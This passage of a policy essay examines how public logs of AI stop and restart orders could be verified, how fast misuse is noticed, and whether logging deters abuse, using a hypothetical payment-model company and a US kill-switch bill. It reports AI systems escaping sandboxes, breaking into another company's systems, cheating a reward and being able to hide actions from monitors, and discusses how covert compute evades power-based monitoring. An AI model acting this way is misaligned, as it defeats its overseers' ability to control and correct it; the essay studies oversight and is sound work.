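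The test may not reveal what processed the invoice. Arden could have switched to a simpler program, or its staff could be paying invoices by hand, and a stop order may permit both. Distinctive mistakes or phrasing might suggest that the stopped model is running again, but another version of it could share them. Getting no answer is also weak evidence that the model is still stopped, because Arden may have closed the service to this client while serving others. Several clients should therefore run tests at random times and keep records that others can check.

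This approach fails for models that Arden uses only internally and for models still in training, because outsiders can't query them. To detect that a stopped training run had restarted, an observer would need access to the computers, their power supply or the people who run them.

### Evidence from chips and networks

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an early way to check whether large training runs follow the rules. Software built into the chips would occasionally save a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The company would keep enough information to show an inspector how a declared training run had produced those weights. Authorities would also track the supply of chips so that nobody could secretly collect enough for a forbidden run.

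Later proposals draw on more kinds of evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper for the research organisation RAND, identifies six largely independent sources: security features in chips, devices that intercept network traffic, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The paper concerns the use of thousands of chips for several months. A payment model that runs on one server for one night would be much harder to find.

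Hardware attestation lets a regulator check which software a chip has loaded. The regulator sends the chip a random number. The chip combines it with a hash of the loaded software and signs the result with a built-in key. The random number shows that the response is new, and the hash shows whether the software is permitted. Kamimura suggests attestation as one way to address records missing from a log.

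Attestation can't reveal a server that the regulator doesn't know about, and a chip without power can't respond, so a missing response is ambiguous here too. The regulator must also trust the chip's design and manufacturer. Baker and colleagues say that chip features could offer the clearest view of what a chip is doing but still pose unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges. Insecure chips might have to be replaced.

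A network tap on the line between Arden's servers and the bank could show whether payment orders were still leaving, but it would be of little use against a copy that used another line. Baker and colleagues think engineers could add taps to existing chips, although the strongest versions would require new hardware next to the chips. They expect that people will be able to get around both chip features and outside devices until research makes substantial progress.

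### What a power meter can show

A power meter doesn't depend on software that Arden controls. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) compares two ways of taking readings. A chip can report its own power, temperature and clock speed, but it updates these readings only tens of times a second. An auditor's probe measures one signal, such as electric current, millions of times a second. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 1,610 samples from 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their program distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy, but it did worse on some deliberately disguised training.

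Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used an approach that suits a stop order better. His detector learned only what permitted work looked like and flagged everything else. He recorded 23.4 hours of current from one NVIDIA H200 chip and counted reading prompts, generating text and idling as permitted work. The detector found all 188 periods of training he inserted into ordinary use, usually within three seconds after they began. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

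During a stop, only idling would be permitted. Kimpson didn't test a detector trained only on idling, but one trained only on text generation flagged every idle sample in the same test, so the two activities produce very different signals at the probe. A detector for idle chips might still have trouble with false alarms. Kimpson's original detector flagged 9% of idle samples on one day and 0.1% on another, and his recording equipment could distort the weak idle signal far more than the signal from a busy chip.

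The one false alarm came during 8.35 hours of idling. At that rate, 100 idle chips would produce about 575 false alarms over a two-day stop. One alarm is too little data for a reliable estimate, but inspectors would need a way to check alarms without visiting the site each time. An alarm also shows only that a chip is doing something other than permitted work, not that it is running Arden's payment model.

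A detector can also fail without raising any alarm. In one of Kimpson's tests, the recordings used to set the alarm threshold included idling, but those used to teach the detector did not. This set the threshold too high, and the detector missed all 188 periods of training. It also raised no false alarms, so it seemed to be working perfectly. Kimpson recommends testing the detector regularly with work that should trigger an alarm. For Arden, this would mean briefly running the stopped model, which would itself be a restart. The officers could log an order for the test that covers one disconnected server for ten seconds.

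Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, ask how much hidden computation a given power reading leaves possible. Part of their answer is an upper limit based on energy, expressed as a share of the machine's capacity:

hidden share ≤ h × (r₁ − r₀) / q + E / (q × C)

Here h is the share of capacity used by declared work, and r₁ and r₀ are the most and least energy that one declared operation could plausibly use. The least energy that a hidden operation could use is q, E is the uncertainty about energy used for cooling and other overheads, and C is the number of operations the machine could perform in the period. Hidden work also has to fit into the time that declared work leaves free.

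During a complete stop, h is zero and the first term disappears, so Arden can't attribute extra power use to permitted work, and only the overheads remain uncertain. After Thursday's partial restart, h is positive again, and Arden could make that attribution. A meter would therefore be less useful for detecting a restart that exceeds its scope, which clients are better placed to notice anyway.

For machines in declared use, the limits were weak. Measurements on NVIDIA A100 chips gave a worst case of 1.16, so the reading couldn't rule out hidden work exceeding the machine's full declared capacity. Kimpson and colleagues reduced this to 0.059 by adding the strictest conditions they considered, which included letting the inspector rerun the declared work. These figures don't apply directly to a machine that should be idle.

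If the order stopped a large training run, a power meter for the whole building might be enough to detect a restart. Training alternates between calculation and communication about once a second, so its power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. In simulations by Kimpson, Baker and Graham (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026), a program that tracked this rhythm detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Against the most effective disguise they tried, it detected at least 87% of runs over a day. They haven't tested the method on a real data centre, and other equipment with a similar rhythm would also trigger it. The method wouldn't detect a restart of Arden's payment model, because that model isn't being trained.

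### Looking for a copy elsewhere

All of these measurements require knowing where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that finding unknown sites is the first part of verification to fail as the necessary computing power shrinks. Satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. If Arden's model fits on eight such chips, it needs about 8 kilowatts, less than a thousandth of the 10-megawatt threshold.

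Sales records might help, but they are incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which estimates that there are 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings for only 15% of the total. Epoch was looking for large sites, so a wider search could find more.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explains that running a finished model is especially hard to rule out because it takes relatively few chips. Inspectors could be confident that nobody was running one only if they monitored virtually every relevant group of chips. A government might attempt that under a treaty on dangerous AI, but Arden's clients couldn't do it to check on a payment model, so their best chance of finding the engineer's copy is to look for its payments.

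### Inspectors and insiders

Inspectors could avoid many of these measurement problems by cutting the power to known machines and making sure it stays off. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, would require this wherever other methods couldn't provide enough assurance. Inspectors or approved equipment would then continually verify that the chips weren't operating. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also propose jointly monitored entrances and cameras inside data centres to show whether anyone adds, removes or modifies chips. They rate monitored entrances as highly feasible within two years.

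*The Closing Window* (2026) treats disconnection as a last resort because it sacrifices the income from models that could safely keep running. That objection is weaker when an order has already stopped the only model on a server. If Arden's servers also run a harmless translation model, cutting the power would stop that too. Arden could move the payment model to dedicated servers beforehand, so that inspectors could switch them off separately. Inspectors would still need a way to find servers that Arden hadn't declared.

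A staff member may know about those servers. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but how well they work depends on how many people are involved in a violation and how loyal those people are. A large training run needs many people, any of whom might report it, but the engineer on Wednesday night may need no help. Interviews would reveal nothing if she was the only one who knew and lied convincingly.

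A colleague might still notice that a supposedly idle server was busy. He could not report this in Arden's log, which accepts only orders signed by an officer. He would need a protected way to take his evidence to the regulator, who could compare it with the log and the bank's records. The regulator could immediately log a hash of the evidence without publishing the colleague's name.

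## How long does it take before misuse is noticed?

Suppose a thief has stolen K1 and K3. Arden's payment model has been off since the stop of 15 July, and one evening the thief uses the keys to sign an order to restart it. Both signatures are valid, so the log issues a receipt, the enforcement point accepts the order, and the model goes back to making 20 payments a minute with its fault unrepaired. Unlike the engineer with the backup, the thief has left a public record, entry 7, but it exposes the misuse only when someone reads it and works out that the officers never signed the order.

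### Adding up the delay

The time between a misused order and public knowledge of it has six parts:

delay = submission + merging + witness signing + wait for the next check + human review + public report

The first three steps end once the witnesses have signed a tree head that covers the order. A monitor's software finds the entry the next time it reads the log. A person then has to decide whether the entry is misuse, for example by phoning the officers whose keys appear on it. If it is, that person has to tell the people at risk.

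The table gives two examples, a fast log and a slow one. The merging times are the longest merge delays that Chrome and Apple allow for newer and older certificate logs. The other figures are assumptions, and each row gives the longest time the step could take. The table omits the public report because its timing depends on what the reviewer decides to do.

| Step | Fast log | Slow log |
|---|---|---|
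| Submission | A few seconds | A few seconds |
| Merging | 1 minute | 24 hours |
| Witness signing | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Wait for the monitor's next check | 10 minutes | 24 hours |
| Human review | 4 hours | 3 days |
| Total | 4 hours 12 minutes | 5 days |
| Share of the total spent on review | 95% | 60% |

If merging and signing in the fast log took no time, the total would fall by two minutes. Halving the review time would save two hours. In the slow log, using better software to merge within a minute and check every ten minutes would cut the total from five days to three days and 12 minutes. Review would then account for almost all of the remaining delay, as it does in the fast log.

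A restart can't take effect until the first three steps are over. The thief's order therefore allows up to 250 minutes of payments (5,000 payments) with the fast log and up to four days (115,200 payments) with the slow log. A false stop is easier to notice because the service fails at once, and the officers will look in the log for the cause without waiting for the monitor's next check.

Review times vary a lot with the kind of misuse. An officer who finds her key on an order she never signed knows within minutes that something is wrong. A regulator checking whether a stop was justified needs the incident file and may need days. Preparing the evidence in advance would help. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any of the most advanced training runs continues. If Arden wrote such a file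 before each restart and put its hash in the entry, a reviewer could start from the file instead of asking for one.

Arden can also arrange for the review to finish before an order takes effect. Its seven-day waiting period for new keys already does this. Even with the slow log's daily checks and three-day reviews, a monitor would identify a bad key change within four days of its appearance in the log, leaving three days to object. A wait of 4 hours and 10 minutes for restarts would let the fast log's reviewers finish before the model made its first payment. It would also delay every genuine restart, which Arden's clients could tolerate but the hospital probably couldn't.

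### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

In one Certificate Transparency case, the human part took far longer than in either illustration. Cloudflare runs a service at the internet address 1.1.1.1 that millions of devices use to look up website addresses. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes how Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for that address without permission, the first on 18 February 2024 and the last on 26 August 2025. Fina said it had been testing its own systems and had made an error entering the address.

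The certificates were in the public logs, and Cloudflare was unusually well placed to find them because it runs both logs and a monitor that warns customers about wrongly issued certificates for their domains. But the first public warning came from outside the company, in a post on the discussion site Hacker News on 1 September 2025. Cloudflare then received private reports through its programme for security flaws on 2 and 3 September, but its staff misrouted both. The right team finally noticed Youfu Zhang's *Incident Report* (2025), posted to a public Mozilla mailing list on 3 September. In it, Zhang pointed out that three of the certificates were still valid.

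| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Fina issues the first certificate | First public post | 561 days |
| First public post | The right team at Cloudflare sees a report | 54 hours |
| The team sees the report | It has a first list of nine certificates | 84 minutes |
| Cloudflare alerts Microsoft | Microsoft confirms that it is blocking the certificates | 9 hours |

If Fina submitted the first certificate promptly and the log took a full day to merge it, merging accounted for less than 0.2% of the 561 days.

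Cloudflare gives three reasons why its monitoring failed. Its system didn't raise alerts for certificates issued to an IP address instead of a domain name. Even if it had, Cloudflare hadn't set up enough filtering to pick out the suspicious ones, and it has too many names and certificates for staff to review by hand. Because the alerts were so noisy, it also hadn't turned them on for all its domains.

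Once Cloudflare looked at the log, it could check every logged certificate for its names and confirm that Fina's were the only unauthorised ones. DigiNotar's investigators were never that certain. Cloudflare still calls the discovery lucky. Most software that uses 1.1.1.1 accepts unlogged certificates, so Fina's certificates could have worked with that software without appearing in a log.

The delay apparently did no harm. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had used the certificates to impersonate its service, and Chrome, Apple, Android and Mozilla didn't trust Fina by default, although Microsoft did. We can't infer from this case how long detection normally takes, because quick discoveries attract less attention and cases that remain unnoticed can't be timed.

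Two of the faults could easily recur at Arden. Its monitoring software might recognise orders for the payment model but ignore those for the invoice model, much as Cloudflare's ignored numerical addresses. It would be safer for the software to raise an alert for any entry it can't interpret. Also, a client who sees K1's signature on an order while that officer is known to be on holiday might write to customer support, where the message could sit for days. Arden should publish a contact address that reaches all the officers and the regulator directly.

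### Few entries and few people watching

Arden has about eight orders a year, so it can send every entry to every officer, and each officer needs perhaps a minute per entry to check whether she signed it.

A shared log would also be short enough for one person to read. If 500 companies each logged eight orders a year, it would receive 4,000 entries, or about 11 a day. If judging each entry took four hours, the reviews would take 16,000 hours a year, or about ten full-time jobs.

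These numbers depend on what counts as a stop order. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes software that monitors the company's Claude models during tests. If a model tries to break out of its test environment, the software blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that can pause a model's session and ask the user to take a closer look. If the log had to include every such interruption, the important orders would be hard to find.

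One pause could also lead to a long series of restart entries. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that OpenAI then paused much of the activity in its research clusters and decided separately for each workload whether it could resume. To keep the log readable, companies could log only orders that authorised people sign, and let one order cover a defined group of workloads.

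If a log has only eight entries a year, an officer goes six or seven weeks between alerts on average. If she changes her phone number or the monitoring software crashes in that time, nobody will notice, because long gaps between alerts are normal.

The four-hour review time in the fast log also depends on someone being at work. Suppose Arden's reviewers work from nine to five, Monday to Friday. An alert at a random time has a 76% chance of arriving while they are out, and the average wait, including alerts they see immediately, is about 15 hours. A thief can time the misuse so that entry 7 sets off an alert just after five on Friday. The alert then waits 64 hours, and by the time the reviewers finish at one o'clock on Monday, the model has made about 82,000 payments instead of 5,000.

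Arden could pay for someone to be on duty at all times, but covering the 168 hours of a week takes more than four people working 40 hours each, and Arden has only three officers. A monitoring company could spread the cost across many clients, but it would still have to reach the officers, since only they know what they signed.

An easier remedy is to decide in advance what happens if nobody can settle the matter. OpenAI has such a rule for monitoring its own models. It aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags worrying activity. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

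Arden could have the enforcement point halt the model again unless both officers confirm a restart within 30 minutes of the alert. With checks every ten minutes, the thief's restart would last at most 40 minutes, enough for 800 payments, even on a Friday night, because the halt wouldn't need anyone to be at work. The officers would have to confirm by some means other than their signing keys, since the thief has those too. However, the rule would also halt a genuine restart whenever either officer missed the alert.

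Halting the model again needn't take long. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on a statement OpenAI published in November 2026, says that the company can now stop output from its research workloads within 35 seconds of a stop instruction. People take much longer than that to decide to give the instruction.

People can also dismiss a genuine alarm. Anthropic uses automated monitors to flag faulty training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practise. The company found that human reviewers had rejected some correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The number of environments had been growing faster than it could vet them. Even a company that sees warning signs may not prevent what follows. OpenAI saw such signs weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks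 before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Arden's reviewers would have the opposite problem to Anthropic's, because real alarms would be rare. Someone who sees her first in two years may well assume that the software is broken. Monthly drills would help. Arden could log a stop order whose scope contains no clients, so that the enforcement point has nothing to do, and check that each officer responds. Drills would then outnumber real orders, and officers might start to ignore both, so the alert itself shouldn't reveal whether the order is a test.

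Drills would also expose monitoring software that no longer captures everything, which is a realistic fault even at a well-funded company. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in 2026 and found a weakness that would have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions from its monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has repaired the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that METR and Redwood haven't verified the repairs.

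### How soon AI companies report their own stops

The statements OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2026 show how long outsiders wait to learn of a stop or restart when there is no public log.

| Event | When it happened | When the company had reported it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI restores limited access to an internal model it had paused | Several weeks before the report | 20 July | Several weeks |
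| OpenAI begins a two-week pause in some training | 4 August at the latest | 18 August | At least 14 days |
| Anthropic pauses outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Several weeks before the report, or earlier | 31 August | At least several weeks |
| OpenAI restarts a large training run it had held back | 28 August | 1 September | 4 days |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | About 20 September | 25 September at the latest | About 5 days at most |
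| OpenAI resumes that training | 1 October | 23 October | 22 days |

The July case involved a model that OpenAI designed to work on its own for long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model repeatedly got around restrictions. In one test, it was told to post its results only on the company's internal messaging system. It spent an hour looking for a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment it ran in, and then posted the results on a public website. OpenAI paused access, added safeguards and restored limited access, but its account does not include the exact date of the pause or the restart.

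The dates of the August pause are also incomplete. On 18 August, OpenAI described a two-week pause as already over, so it must have begun by 4 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) is more precise about the large run, which restarted on 28 August once new safety and security requirements were in place.

Anthropic's pause followed three incidents in which Claude models gained access to real computer systems during tests. The company disclosed the incidents on 30 July and the pause a month later. By then, according to Reuters, the pause had lasted "several weeks" and the outside tests had resumed.

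The September pause allows the clearest comparison between a stop and its restart. OpenAI paused training after a model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It had made the pause public by 25 September, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a company statement, released on 23 October, that training had resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. For the three weeks in between, anyone who relied on OpenAI's announcements would have thought training was still paused.

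A log could have shortened that gap to minutes if OpenAI's systems had required a logged order before the training could resume. Readers would only have needed to see that a restart had happened, without reviewing whether it was justified. The gain would have been smaller in the four-day August case.

A log would also show which training runs were off and when each one restarted, which the companies' statements leave unclear. On 31 August, Anthropic said that most of the training it had paused was running again, but that some high-risk environments remained off. The next day, OpenAI said that it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report from December, says that Anthropic later delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks, for reasons unrelated to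 any security incident, but gives no dates for the delay.

Some decisions take even longer to become public. Anthropic also reported in its August post that it had discarded three days of a model's training in February, after the model learned to cheat its reward system, and had frozen all changes to its training environments for about a month from April. Neither was a stop order of the kind Arden signs, but outsiders would have had similar reasons to want to know about them. If Anthropic hadn't mentioned them elsewhere, the first took about six months to become public and the second more than four.

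OpenAI has its own reason to want other companies' stops on record. According to InfoCom, it cites its pause as an example of a costly safety decision it had to make without knowing whether its competitors apply comparable standards. A shared log would show each company when the others had stopped and restarted, though not what standards they apply.

None of these gaps is evidence of misuse. The companies disclosed the events voluntarily and had no duty to log them. Whether they had other legal duties is a separate matter. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general as saying that 80 incidents showed a "loss of control".

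The table also covers only two companies and the stops they chose to report. If either company halted a model this year and has not reported it, the delay in noticing that stop is still growing.

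## Does public logging deter abuse of stop authority?

Faster discovery limits the damage from an abuse that someone has already committed. A public log might also discourage people from trying, because an officer who expects outsiders to read her order has a reason not to sign a bad one. This effect depends on five conditions:

1. The log records the abuse.
2. Someone notices it.
3. They find out who was responsible.
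4. Someone with power over that person imposes a punishment.
5. The abuser cares enough about the punishment to give up the gain.

Any of the first four can fail even when the earlier ones hold, so the chance of punishment is the product of their probabilities. Suppose the log records 95% of abuses, readers notice 90% of those, investigators find the culprit in 80% of the cases they know about, and half of those culprits suffer for it:

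0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.34

With these invented figures, the log misses only one abuse in twenty, yet an abuser has about two chances in three of escaping punishment. For the fifth condition, suppose an Arden officer could earn €100,000 by stopping the model as a favour to a competitor. If she weighs the risk coolly, only a punishment that would cost her more than about €290,000 will deter her.

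| Change to the example | Chance of punishment |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| The log records every abuse | 36% |
| Recording, noticing and identification never fail | 50% |
| Nine in ten identified culprits suffer for it | 62% |
| One in twenty identified culprits suffers for it | 3% |

A product of probabilities can't exceed the smallest of them. So if Arden's board punishes only one identified culprit in twenty, better hashes and more witnesses can't raise the chance of punishment above 5%.

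Deterrence also depends on how likely a potential abuser thinks she is to be caught. An officer who believes the regulator checks the log every morning may be deterred even if nobody reads it. Close monitoring has no deterrent effect on someone who has never heard of the log.

### Hidden and open abuse

The log contributes only as much as it changes the odds, and that depends on whether the abuse needs secrecy. These figures, also invented, illustrate this.

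| | Recorded | Noticed | Culprit found | Punished | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden abuse, internal log only | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6% |
| Hidden abuse, public log | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 34% |
| Open abuse, internal log only | 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 36% |
| Open abuse, public log | 0.95 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 38% |

A secret change of keys helps the abuser only while the other officers don't know about it, so a public log entry threatens the scheme. An unjustified stop doesn't depend on secrecy. When Arden cuts off a client during a price dispute, the client notices within minutes, and Arden may want it to. The log records this abuse rather than preventing it, but it does preserve the reason the officers gave, so they can't replace it with a better one once the dispute reaches court.

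The figures for hidden abuse apply only to an abuser who uses an order. A well-informed abuser will look for a way to avoid one, such as the engineer's backup, and for her the first factor is close to zero. The log can then discourage her only if she fears that a client or the bank will see the model working.

### Five kinds of abuser

The odds also depend on who the abuser is. The first two factors in the next table are the same for every abuser because a log records all orders the same way.

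| Abuser | Recorded | Noticed | Culprit found | Punished | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee with a key | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 62% |
| Executive | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 17% |
| Government official | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 8% |
| Key thief | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 7% |
| Foreign state | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.5% |

An employee who abuses stop authority has the most to fear, because her key is on the order and her employer can dismiss her. She also needs a second officer to sign, and that officer runs the same risk.

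An executive can tell two officers to sign an order without appearing in the log himself. Arden could require each entry to name whoever asked for the order. The officers would have good reason to insist on this, since otherwise they would take the blame. The log may deter the executive mainly by making his subordinates harder to persuade.

Readers can usually tell which government office issued an order, although the law sometimes makes this harder than it should be. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a survey of legal powers to halt AI systems, describes a South Korean statute that allows the head of any central government agency to require an emergency shutdown when lives are in imminent danger. A log would at least show which agency had used the power. Punishing an official is harder, because she may have acted within her legal authority and on grounds that she can keep secret.

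An order sent with a stolen key carries someone else's name, so an officer who discovers the theft still doesn't know who did it. But the log makes stolen keys less valuable, because Arden will remove them sooner. A thief who expects only 40 minutes of use may decide the break-in isn't worth the trouble. This can deter him even if he doesn't fear punishment, so the 7% in the table understates the log's effect on him.

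The same is true of a foreign state that wants to restart a model quietly and keep its access for later. But a state that wants to disrupt payments publicly doesn't need secrecy, and it might even welcome a log entry confirming that it had succeeded.

### A government kill switch

The official's case has a real counterpart in the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to stop an AI system. The bill applies to systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, and to companies that earned at least $500 million from such a system in the previous year, so Arden is probably far too small to be covered.

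| Question | Answer in the bill |
|---|---|
| Who may order a stop? | The Secretary, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence |
| On what ground? | The Secretary determines that a "covered incident" has occurred |
| What may the order require? | Proportionate action, up to a full shutdown |
| Who learns of it? | Congress, from the Secretary's report, and the system's users, from the company |
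| Who checks what? | The department checks whether the company obeyed |
| How can the company object? | It can petition the Secretary within 48 hours, or ask a federal appeals court for review within 60 days |
| Whom can the department fine? | The company, up to $20 million a day for violating an emergency order |
| How does a stop end? | No provision |

A covered incident can be interference with a lawful shutdown, a system's concealment of its actions from a monitor, or unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage. It can also be a "loss-of-control scenario", which includes any case outside testing in which a system pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend. An official looking for a pretext would probably choose this category, because many ordinary malfunctions could fit it.

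Most of the checks are on the company. It must preserve the model's weights and operating records and confirm that it has carried out the order. The department then verifies this by audit or inspection. The petition goes to the Secretary who gave the order, and filing it doesn't suspend the order. If she doesn't answer within five days, the petition is treated as refused. The appeals court is the only outside body for which the bill provides a role in overturning her decision. Congress receives her reasons, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and doesn't require anyone to publish it. No penalty applies to an official who orders a stop in bad faith.

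The bill also doesn't explain how a stop ends. The Secretary can presumably withdraw the order, but the bill sets no review date or conditions for resuming service. A company that repairs its system on day 61 has missed both deadlines for objecting. The company must tell users about the stop, but nobody has to tell them when it ends. Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that none fully explains when a halted system may run again.

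An official could exploit this silence without attracting attention. Suppose the Secretary publicly orders a justified stop, and the company repairs the fault within a week. She then privately lets its managers know that approval to restart would come faster if they withdrew a lawsuit against the government.

### What a log would add to the bill

A logging rule could require the Secretary to sign and publish every stop, restart and change of scope. Each stop entry would state its legal ground and review date and include a hash of her written determination, so the appeals court could detect later changes to it. Each restart would need its own entry listing its conditions, so a long unexplained delay after a repair would at least be visible. But if a private bargain changed only the timing, the entry would look normal.

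Over several years, readers could also count the stops against each company. But the bill exempts nonpublic information that companies give the department, which would include most of their incident reports, from freedom-of-information laws. Readers might see five stops against one company and none against its rival without knowing whether the rival had similar incidents. The department could reduce this problem by publishing the number of reports from each company and the broad type of each incident. The exemption doesn't obviously cover the Secretary's own orders, so publishing those orders looks compatible with the bill unless she classifies them.

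A recent stop suggests how much publicity achieves without these details. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company had to disable both for all customers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, reported that the government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and contained no specific details of the national security concern. According to Perez, the directive remains unpublished and its legal basis unstated. Access returned in stages until 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a filter to block the jailbreak method that had worried the government.

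Nobody has shown that this order was an abuse. As a test of logging, it resembles the open cases in the earlier table, because the public knew about the stop within hours and a log could hardly have informed them sooner. But a log with mandatory fields could have added the legal ground and the terms of each stage of the restart.

In the same month, OpenAI held back its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, so there was no order to log. In Perez's account, the company complied under protest on the basis of voluntary agreements. If public orders become embarrassing, officials may make more such requests. A log could include them only if companies had to record any government request to halt or delay a model, including one made by telephone.

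### The dispute over the bill

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that the AI Kill Switch Act was "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to solve a real emergency (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*). He is especially worried about government control over a technology that carries information and speech. The article also describes a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch", which its backers abandoned partly because it might threaten speech and create a single point of failure. Thierer also thinks that companies would meet the government's minimum standard and stop competing on safety.

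The bill's sponsors, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, make the opposite case in *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. They say that no law requires developers of powerful models to be able to shut them down, and that the government had to use an export law, "awkwardly", to halt Anthropic's models in June. Lieu wants a clear authority and process instead. The statement cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported mandatory shutdown capability, but that figure doesn't measure how many would trust a particular official to use it.

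Lieu's point about June also applies to misuse. A government that will stop models anyway may do less harm under a statute with an appeal and a report to Congress than under an unpublished letter. But the bill leaves the export power in place, so an official who found the new procedure inconvenient could go back to the old one, and a log limited to orders under the bill would not include the resulting order.

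As of 26 November 2026, the bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January. Otherwise its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, in which Democrats will control both chambers, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Lieu will then hold the fourth-highest post among House Democrats. Moran will co-chair a new House caucus on AI safety.

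A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would give a similar power to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). If both bills became law, two departments could stop the same company, so a log would need to cover orders from both.

### What warnings did in a hospital

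There seems to be no public log of AI stop orders in operation, so nobody has measured whether one deters abuse. Studies of other monitored workers can test parts of the argument that it would.

The most encouraging evidence comes from a large American hospital, whose monitoring system flagged 444 staff for opening patients' records without permission between January and July 2018. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) compared 219 who received an email the same night with 225 who received none. The email told them that the hospital had identified the access and that it violated privacy.

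| | Warned | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 219 | 225 |
| Staff who did it again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Further violations | 4 | 326 |

The hospital disciplined nobody until the trial was over, so actual punishment didn't cause the difference, though staff who received the email may well have expected to be punished.

The system had also recorded the 225 people in the comparison group, and 40% of them did it again. The record had little visible effect on them until somebody told them about it. For Arden, this suggests that the monitor should contact the signer as soon as it notices a doubtful order, as well as alerting the regulator.

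The trial is limited evidence about logging stop and restart commands. Everyone in it had already broken the rule once, so it can't show whether monitoring prevents a first offence, and one bad restart order may be all an abuser needs. Almost all of the repeat violations (313 of the 326 in the unwarned group) involved the same patient as before, which looks more like persistent curiosity about one person than calculated fraud. The emails were also private, and a log entry that hundreds of clients can read might frighten an officer more, or might provoke her to defend what she did.

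The paper's title calls the trial nonrandomized, but Jiang and colleagues write that the hospital chose the warned staff at random. The methods section also includes a sentence about Medicaid costs that seems to belong to another study. Culbertson works for Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to patient records. The difference between 2% and 40% is too large to attribute to chance, but an independent replication would be useful.

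### What cameras did on patrol

A much larger trial, reported in *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras* (Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, 2019), found no clear effect. When the police in Washington, D.C., introduced body-worn cameras, the trial randomly assigned 1,189 officers to wear one and 1,035 to go without, and compared the groups over about seven months. The main analysis covered the 1,922 officers who worked in the city's seven police districts.

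| Outcome, per 1,000 officers a year | Estimated effect of cameras | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of force | +74 | 87 |
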